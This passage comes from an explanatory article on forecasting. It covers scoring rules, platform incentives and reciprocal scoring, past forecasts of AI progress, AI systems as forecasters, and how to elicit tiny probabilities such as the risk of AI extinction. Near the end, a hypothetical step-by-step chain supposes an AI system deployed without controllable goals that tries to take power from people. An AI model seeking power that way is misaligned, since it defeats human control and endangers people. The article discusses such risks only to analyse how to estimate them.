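| Quantile, 50% level | Median of 4 hours | 0 | 2 hours |
| Quantile, 90% level | 90% quantile of 8 hours | 0.4 hours | 0 |
| CRPS | Whole distribution | 0.48 hours | 2.88 hours |

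An equivalent formula, which Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) give in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, is easier to interpret:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast, and E is the average over them. (They put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.) The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second improves the score when the forecaster expresses uncertainty. If someone states a single value with certainty, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

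The log score is a local rule, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, while the CRPS is a global rule and also depends on where the rest of the probability was. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Scoring Rules* illustrates this with two forecasts of the goals in a football match that have the same log score but different CRPS. In the time-horizon example, a second forecaster might give 20% to 8 hours and 80% to 64 hours. If the horizon is 8 hours, both forecasters have a log score of −1.61, but the second has a CRPS of 35.8 hours, compared with 2.88 for the first. A forecast scores better under a global rule if more of its probability is close to the outcome, which matters when being nearly right is useful. Metaculus considered both kinds of rule for continuous questions, and its scores are all based on the log score.

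### Mean or median

When forecasters give only one number for an uncertain quantity, the scoring rule determines which number they should give. If they state a, the expected squared error is

variance + (mean − a)²,

which is lowest when a is the mean. Absolute error works differently. Raising a by a small amount increases the error whenever the outcome is below a and reduces it by the same amount whenever the outcome is above a. These effects balance at the median.

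For a skewed quantity, the best forecast can depend heavily on the scoring rule. For the illustrative AI incident described earlier, it is $11.8 million under squared error and $1 million under absolute error. People who agree completely about the probabilities could therefore give either number if asked for a "best guess" without being told the rule.

A dispute of this kind arose over LEAP's report, which originally said that the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid progress" scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030, and it scored the answers by squared error.

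For example, suppose a panel has 57 members and a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, 49 members will call it rapid. If it isn't, 13 will still call it rapid. The mean is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 members, which is 37% of the panel. The median is 13 members, or 23%. Under squared error, this forecaster therefore does best on average by answering 37%. Someone who is sure that 37% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" whatever happens would give the same answer, so the answer doesn't reveal how likely a forecaster thinks rapid progress is.

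After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected its announcement of the panel, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, so some respondents may have given the probability of rapid progress instead.

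The institute chose this format partly because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote of the panel can be counted. It also argued that a panel's collective judgement is more reliable than one member's. A panelist who will always call progress rapid can still give a useful forecast of what the others will say. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify reporting the answer as a probability of rapid progress. The institute could have avoided this problem by also asking each panelist for that probability, even though nobody could score it objectively.

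### Open-ended quantities

When an outcome has no upper limit, a few questions can dominate an average score. Suppose one forecaster predicts a horizon of 1 hour and it turns out to be 10, while another predicts 10 hours and it turns out to be 100. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but the squared errors are 81 and 8,100. The CRPS has a milder version of this problem because it also depends on the scale of the quantity. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues give the example that an average CRPS for rainfall forecasts gives more weight to places with more variable rain. Averaging over years of AI progress would similarly give the most weight to the latest years, when horizons are longest.

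Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale counts equal ratios as equal errors, but it also changes which forecast minimizes expected squared error. In an earlier example, the horizon after a year was equally likely to be 24, 96 or 384 hours. The mean, 168 hours, minimizes expected squared error in hours, while the geometric mean, 96 hours, minimizes expected squared error in the logarithm of hours. The median, also 96 hours, minimizes expected absolute error on either scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values.

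The better scale depends on the use. A ratio is a sensible measure of how well someone understands a growth trend. But an insurer loses far more if damage is $10 billion instead of $1 billion than if it is $10 million instead of $1 million, and a logarithmic scale counts these errors equally. A logarithmic scale also can't handle zero, a problem for quantities such as deaths, where zero may be the most likely outcome.

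The log score avoids much of this choice. Switching from hours to the logarithm of hours adds ln y to every forecaster's log score. Since y is the same for everyone, the differences between forecasters don't change.

An evaluator who cares mostly about large outcomes can use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which weights the thresholds x inside the integral. Each threshold still contributes a Brier score, so the rule stays proper. If only thresholds above 4 hours count, the illustrative forecast scores 2.56 hours when the horizon is 8 hours and 0.16 hours when it is 4 hours or less. Multiplying the whole score by a larger weight whenever the outcome is large would make the rule improper, for the same reason as the tenfold penalty above.

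Metaculus scores outcomes differently depending on whether they fall within a question's range. Within the range, it uses the log of the density at the outcome, after adding 0.01 to the density everywhere to prevent extremely low scores. If the outcome is above an open upper bound, Metaculus scores the forecast as if the question were whether the outcome would exceed the bound, so the score doesn't depend on how far above the bound the outcome is. For example, a forecaster who gave 5% to a horizon above a bound of 1,000 hours gets the same log score, ln 0.05 or about −3.0, whether the horizon turns out to be 1,001 hours or a million. An older version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the chance baseline, to which the site compares forecasts, also has 5% beyond each open bound.

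### When expected scores are infinite

With a heavy enough tail, some expected scores don't exist as finite numbers. A Pareto distribution with a tail index between 1 and 2 has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so every single-number forecast has an infinite expected squared error. It is still possible to compare two forecasts a and b on the same outcome, because

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = (b − a)(2y − a − b).

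When two forecasts of an outcome y are compared by squared error, the y² terms cancel, and the average difference eventually favours the forecast closer to the mean. But y still has infinite variance, so one very large outcome can reverse the ranking even after many questions. At a tail index of 1 or below, the mean is also infinite, and the higher of two forecasts always has the better expected score, so no forecast is best.

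The CRPS works for heavier tails than squared error because it grows in proportion to the outcome y rather than y². Its expected value is finite as long as the mean of the outcome is finite. If the tail index is 1 or below, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, even the correct one.

Logarithms solve this. If X follows a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index α, then ln(X/m) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, which is finite for any positive α. The correct forecast's expected log score is finite too:

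ln(α/m) − 1 − 1/α

The log density of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so its expected log score is minus infinity if the outcomes come from a Pareto distribution with an index of 2 or below. In theory, the log score therefore penalises a thin-tailed forecast of a heavy-tailed quantity without limit, but in practice a very large outcome has to occur first. No average score can reveal errors in a part of the tail that the outcomes haven't reached.

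### Early resolution and competition

A proper scoring rule can still create bad incentives if a platform applies it carelessly. A question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only as yes. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the time the question is open. If it stopped averaging at resolution, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later, because if the question resolved yes early, only the high forecast would be scored.

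In the older FAQ's example, someone has a 20% chance of losing their job this week and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Honest forecasts are 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the average stops when the question resolves, a forecaster who gives these earns 36 points on average, while one who starts at 99% earns 68. Metaculus therefore continues the average to the planned closing date and counts the remaining time as zero. The honest forecaster then earns 56 points on average, and the one who starts at 99% earns 48. Many AI questions have this form, including any about whether a capability will arrive by a given year.

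Scoring forecasters against each other can also reward them for making others do worse. Metaculus' Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that a forecaster could improve a relative score by opening fake accounts and making bad forecasts with them. For example, if a forecaster believes and states 60% while ten others state 50%, her expected Peer score is about 2. If she adds ten fake accounts that state 1%, it rises to about 106. Even without fake accounts, a relative score gives people a reason to keep useful information to themselves.

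### Questions nobody can settle in time

These rules can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. Forecasts for 2100 won't resolve in time to reward anyone, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government didn't adopt. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes dividing forecasters with good track records into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

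Other results are also stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Including forecasters who are known to answer in good faith helps rule out the lazy answers, because the others then have to match a serious estimate.

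Private information is also a problem, since a forecaster gains nothing from evidence that the other team hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But opponents who search the same sources tend to miss the same things, so the real chance could be much higher.

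A study in June 2021 tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for matching the forecasts of a skilled panel. Its 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The median participant's standardised squared error, where lower is better, was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Reciprocal scoring therefore did about as well as scoring against actual outcomes, at least for short-term questions and with a skilled panel to predict.

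Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a measure that used five percentiles per question (−0.51 against −0.61). But that measure isn't proper, because it adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, which rewards people for putting all five percentiles in the same place. In Karger and colleagues' example, percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and an actual temperature of 75 give a total of 1,125, while stating 80 degrees five times would have given 125. The quantile score would have been a better test of the forecast distributions.

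Their other study used the method for its intended purpose. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median forecast for deaths that year without new policies was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021, they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by late September.

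These results support the main objection to reciprocal scoring, that it rewards shared error. A forecaster who correctly expected 379,000 deaths would have earned more by stating something near 280,000 if she knew what the other team thought. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, although the average difference was only about 15%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They suggest collecting both ordinary and reciprocal forecasts on the same questions, so that organisers can check how closely the two match once outcomes are known.

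The objection is especially serious for extreme outcomes, because evidence for an unusually large disaster may persuade only a few forecasters at first, and reciprocal scoring rewards those few for moving towards the median.

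## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in recent years, while the AI 2027 scenario overestimated it. The resolved questions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a single cause can decide many of them at once.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most detailed record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as shorter-term developments in the same fields. According to a post Williams wrote with the institute, the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

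The tournament had four stages. Participants first made individual forecasts and explained their reasons, and later joined teams that discussed the questions and produced a team forecast. Each team wrote up the strongest argument for its median, along with arguments for higher and lower values. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

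By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses those 38. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred. The last column is calculated from these probabilities.

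| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
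| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

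In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have been more accurate on AI partly because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

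Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a reason not to read too much into their success, since a no-change rule does very well on disasters that don't occur but would have missed all four AI results in the table.

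Early resolution may also have skewed the sample. The olympiad question asked what year an AI system would win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only because a system had won by then. If none had, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would not yet have received credit for their low probability.

### How much the four AI results prove

If we treat each of the four AI results as a yes-or-no event, we can use Bayes' rule to measure how strongly they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. A reader who starts with even odds on which group's forecasts are better would multiply those odds by the probability the experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability the superforecasters gave.

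If the four results were independent, the ratios in the table multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The experts' forecasts imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four results, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. The reader would end up about 98% confident in the experts.

But the results probably weren't independent. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and a better language model tends to score higher on all three. In the extreme case, a single underlying level of progress determines all four results, and any level high enough for olympiad gold is high enough for the other three. The chance of all four is then the chance of gold, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. That favours the experts by only 3.7 to 1, for a final confidence in them of 79%. If we use the forecasts for one of the benchmarks instead of gold, the ratio is between 2.2 and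 3.5 to 1, depending on the benchmark.

The separate probabilities don't determine where the true ratio lies between about 3 to 1 and 65 to 1. For the three benchmarks, the low end seems more plausible to me because they have so much in common, but the olympiad result may have added some independent evidence.

Dependence of this kind also makes a calibration record look more informative than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of 20 AI questions and 8 of the events happen. If the questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 8 or more about once in 2,400 such sets. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of rapid AI progress, in which case each event has a 55% chance, and a 90% chance of slower progress, in which case each has a 5% chance. Every event still has a 10% chance overall, but 8 or more now happen about once in 11 sets. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

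A formula gives the size of the effect. Let n questions have the same probability p, and let every pair have correlation ρ. The share of events that happen then has variance

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the variance for a smaller number of independent questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In the example, ρ is 0.25, so the 20 questions are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, or 4. Adding questions about unrelated subjects helps much more.

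Forecasters could show how far they think events depend on each other by giving probabilities for combinations of outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests AI forecasters this way. In half of its questions, they give the probability of each combination of outcomes for two events, such as a record high for the US stock market and a US recession. The version for human forecasters, whose time is expensive, leaves these pairs out, so it can't show whether people handle them better than AI systems do.

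The XPT's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, if he doesn't.

### Later forecasts

LEAP, the institute's expert panel, has also underestimated progress on some questions. A survey that closed on 20 December 2025 included the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

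The gap looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented under the institute's report that the set had only 15 problems, so the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier systems had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the combined total by only two. If the 15 problems were a random sample, five correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%.

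This noise matters more because the question resolves on the best score. A lucky result counts permanently, even if later systems do worse on a new set of problems, so a forecaster should predict a higher number than the best system's expected score on one test.

AI models nearly reached LEAP's forecast for METR's time horizons even sooner. Experts forecast that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, while the median superforecaster said 3.5 and the median member of the public said 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the survey was still open on 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

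That passed the public's median with almost eight months left. A further 10% increase would pass the experts' median too, and would take 17 days at a doubling time of 131 days. At the same rate, the horizon would reach about 11 hours by the end of the year, more than three times the experts' median. This projection is an illustration, since horizons jump when companies release new systems. Still, half of all outcomes should exceed a calibrated median, so one such result wouldn't show that the panel is miscalibrated.

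The AI 2027 scenario instead overestimated the pace of progress. Its curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, but the longest METR had measured as of April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and Mythos fell short of 4 hours in May. Progress on this measure was therefore more than four months behind the scenario. The delay doesn't refute the scenario's central claim that AI systems will greatly speed up AI research, but it is a reason to expect the speedup later than the original curve suggested.

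### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and they have improved quickly. ForecastBench releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, drawn from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public datasets. It uses only questions whose outcomes are not yet known, because a system might have seen the outcome of an older question in its training data. Choosing questions resolved after that data ends would not reliably prevent this, since a developer's estimate of the end date may be wrong.

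In the first round, held in 2024, Karger, Chen and colleagues compared AI systems with superforecasters and the public on 200 questions. The superforecasters' median clearly beat the best AI system. Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median member of the public.

LEAP later asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI systems had probably reached parity. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity means the AI and superforecaster scores are statistically indistinguishable. AI systems hadn't clearly beaten the superforecasters, but they had come close much sooner than the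 later forecasts suggested.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* sets out objections to comparisons of this kind. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific:

- The superforecasters' score comes from one exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty.
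- Many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgement.
- The benchmark tests many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. For example, if 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 64%.

Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions at the same time, which avoids relying on an old human score. The table gives the bot team's scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the professionals did better.

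| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

These scores are based on the log score, multiplied by 100. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did. By summer 2026, the difference had almost disappeared.

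The summer difference between the teams wasn't statistically significant, but either team could have a modest real advantage. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to +6 points. Among individuals, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won Metaculus' seasonal cup for the first time. AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup is a looser comparison than the one between the two teams, because it ranks entrants by total points, which also depend on how many questions they answer and how often they update. Software can easily do both, which is useful to anyone who needs many forecasts but isn't the same as better judgement on each question.

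Tournament rank also doesn't always match financial success. One developer at the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, though the firm didn't finish in the cup's top five. FutureSearch, which came fifth, had gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. The developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and a case selected for being so extreme is weak evidence of what a typical accurate forecaster would earn.

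Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further than the team results, claiming that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. It adds that this success may not carry over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts at the institute thought the systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

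ForecastBench's main limitation for open-ended outcomes is that it contains only yes-or-no questions. In one template, forecasters predict whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Rises of 11% and 1,000% both resolve as yes, so a forecast gets the same Brier score either way. A system could match superforecasters on thousands of such questions and still be badly wrong about how large the extreme cases will be.

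Long-range forecasts are also mostly untested. ForecastBench includes questions about dates from a week to ten years ahead, but even the three-year forecasts made in 2024 won't resolve until 2027. Until a prediction-market question resolves, the benchmark scores each forecast by its distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. This works if the crowd is roughly right, but it penalises a system that correctly predicts an extreme outcome before the crowd does.

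### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The experts in the XPT gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters both to the AI progress that occurred and to long-run catastrophe from AI. Their better record on AI benchmarks may not make their warnings of catastrophe more credible.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group of participants materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if people weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when the outcome is too far off for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

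The questions resolved so far haven't settled the disagreement over long-run risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks, every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

This doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. The accuracy scores covered several fields, not just AI, and chance affects any score based on 38 questions. If chance accounted for three quarters of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most concerned about AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. Where the two sides made similar forecasts for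 2025, the results couldn't show which side was right about 2100.

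## Estimating and checking very small probabilities

If a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and the true chance is 1%, the mistake will rarely show. Suppose someone gives near-zero probabilities to n independent events that each really have probability p. The chance that none of them happens is

(1 − p)^n.

An evaluator needs roughly 3/p independent questions, each with probability p of the event happening, for a 95% chance of seeing even one event. That means 299 questions when p is 1%, 2,995 when it is 0.1%, and about 3 million when it is one in a million.

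A single event is also weak evidence that a forecaster was overconfident. If 300 independent events each have a true chance of 0.1%, at least one happens 26% of the time. To tell 0.1% from 1% with less than a 5% risk of error either way, an evaluator needs about 650 independent questions, and should conclude 1% if three or more of the events happen and 0.1% otherwise.

The forecaster who states the lower probability has the better score until one of the events occurs. Under the log score, a forecast of 0.1% gains only 0.009 over a forecast of 1% each time the event doesn't occur, but a single occurrence cancels the gains from about 250 questions. If the true chance is 1%, the forecaster who states 0.1% has an even chance of still leading after 69 questions.

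Shared causes weaken any calibration record, and they can make even 3,000 questions uninformative. Suppose 3,000 possible AI accidents all require the same breakthrough, which has a 2% chance of occurring. There is then at least a 98% chance that none of the accidents happens.

The tournaments that first identified superforecasters avoided very small probabilities. Their organisers chose questions about outcomes they judged to be between 10% and 90% likely, because forecasters learn little from questions with nearly certain answers. A superforecaster's record is therefore good evidence that they can tell 20% from 40%, but hardly any evidence that they can tell 0.1% from 1%. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says there is very little research on how accurate people are at such low probabilities.

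### Estimates of human extinction

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated many probabilities of this size. The table gives median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, Karger's interview and the tournament's data. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity. In the AI rows, the experts are AI specialists. The ratios are calculated from the medians.

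| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |

As the probabilities get smaller, the gap between the groups shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio. Karger explains that the better measure depends on the use. Expected damage is probability multiplied by loss, so an estimate eight times as high makes the expected damage eight times as large. For a government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%, the difference between 12% and 2% matters because only 2% is below that limit.

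Forecasters within each group disagreed much more than the medians suggest. On AI extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' nonzero answers spanned about eleven orders of magnitude. The AI experts' answers for 2100 were closer together, but their answers for 2030 spanned about ten. People who had read the same background material are unlikely to have had evidence that differed by so much. Some of the range probably comes from how they turn "extremely unlikely" into a number.

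People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may believe the world is fragile in general, which would be a real reason for all three estimates to be high. Or they may just be more pessimistic, or use larger numbers to express the same degree of worry. Karger thinks the data can't separate these explanations.

The truth also doesn't have to lie between the two medians. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Dropout was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Karger adds that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, while three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong.

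The institute also found that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This is some evidence for the lower estimates if the skill carries over to predicting events. But people with unusual views may misjudge what others think and still be right about the risk.

### How wording changed the answers

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

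In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

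The AI estimate therefore fell by a factor of 600,000. In a population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The new format replaced percentages with odds and also added a list of rare events, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Percentages may draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, while the list may have drawn them towards very small probabilities. A reader of the announcement suggested also showing rare events as percentages and common events as odds, which would separate the two effects.

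The institute tested part of this by removing the least likely events from the list. Several people then chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have been copying a number from the list or may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". In the second case, neither their percentage nor their odds is a good estimate of what they believe.

Karger illustrates the opposite problem with an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, she said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at perhaps 15%.

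By September 2024 the institute hadn't tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to change their answers less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, it would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

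### Comparison events and practice

Comparison events may still make people more accurate, and researchers can test this on risks with known frequencies. Karger tried this informally on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first put the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting below 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that fatal allergies were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the true figure as around 1 in 50,000.

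One successful example can't show that the method works on average. The institute has been running a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking for low and mid-range probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that the pattern might not persist with more data.

Even a clear result on lightning deaths would not fully show how well people forecast AI extinction, which has no comparable past record. Karger proposes intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time. Forecasters can still use the past record to answer these, but they must also allow for changes in technology.

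Another option is to ask forecasters for an extreme quantile instead of a tiny probability. Karger and colleagues suggest this in their 2022 proposals for forecasting existential risk. For example, a question could ask for the number of deaths that a given cause has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding. Forecasters then answer in deaths, which they may find easier to picture than small percentages, but they still have to understand what 0.1% means.

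They also propose practice in simulated worlds, where the organisers know the true probabilities and can give immediate feedback on forecasts below 1%. A simulation can produce thousands of rare events in an afternoon, which solves the sample-size problem for training. But the skill may not carry over to real forecasts. As they acknowledge, a century of research has found that training in one subject often fails to help in another, even when the underlying problems are similar.

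### Splitting an event into steps

A forecaster can also break an unlikely event into steps that are each likely enough to think about. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the steps, each conditional on the ones before it. A hypothetical chain for extinction from AI by 2100 might be:

| Step, given all earlier steps | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers build an AI system capable of causing extinction | 60% |
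| They deploy it without being able to control its goals | 30% |
| The system tries to take power from people | 40% |
| People fail to stop it | 20% |
| Everyone dies as a result | 10% |
| Whole chain | 0.14% |

Each of the five judgements is at least 10%, a range where forecasters have some practice. But the errors multiply. If every step should be one and a half times as likely, the total is 1.1%, nearly eight times the original estimate.

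It is easy to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. Someone might give the fourth step 20% based on how often people lose control of ordinary software. But a system that has already passed the first three steps would be much harder to stop, and if the right figure is 60%, the total triples to 0.43%.

Even if every number in the chain is correct, the result is only a lower bound, because any route the chain omits would raise the total. The chain covers a system that takes power on its own initiative, but not, for example, a group that uses AI to make a pathogen. If the forecaster has left out three separate routes with a 0.1% chance each, the true total is about 0.44%.

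Listing more routes corrects this but can introduce other errors. Karmarkar and Kupor reported in 2023 that seeing low probabilities for the separate routes to an outcome makes the outcome seem less likely, perhaps because the low numbers make people think of unlikeliness. Ingendahl proposes instead that some people break the rules of probability when they combine the numbers. For example, ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one occurs, but a person who averages them would answer 2%.

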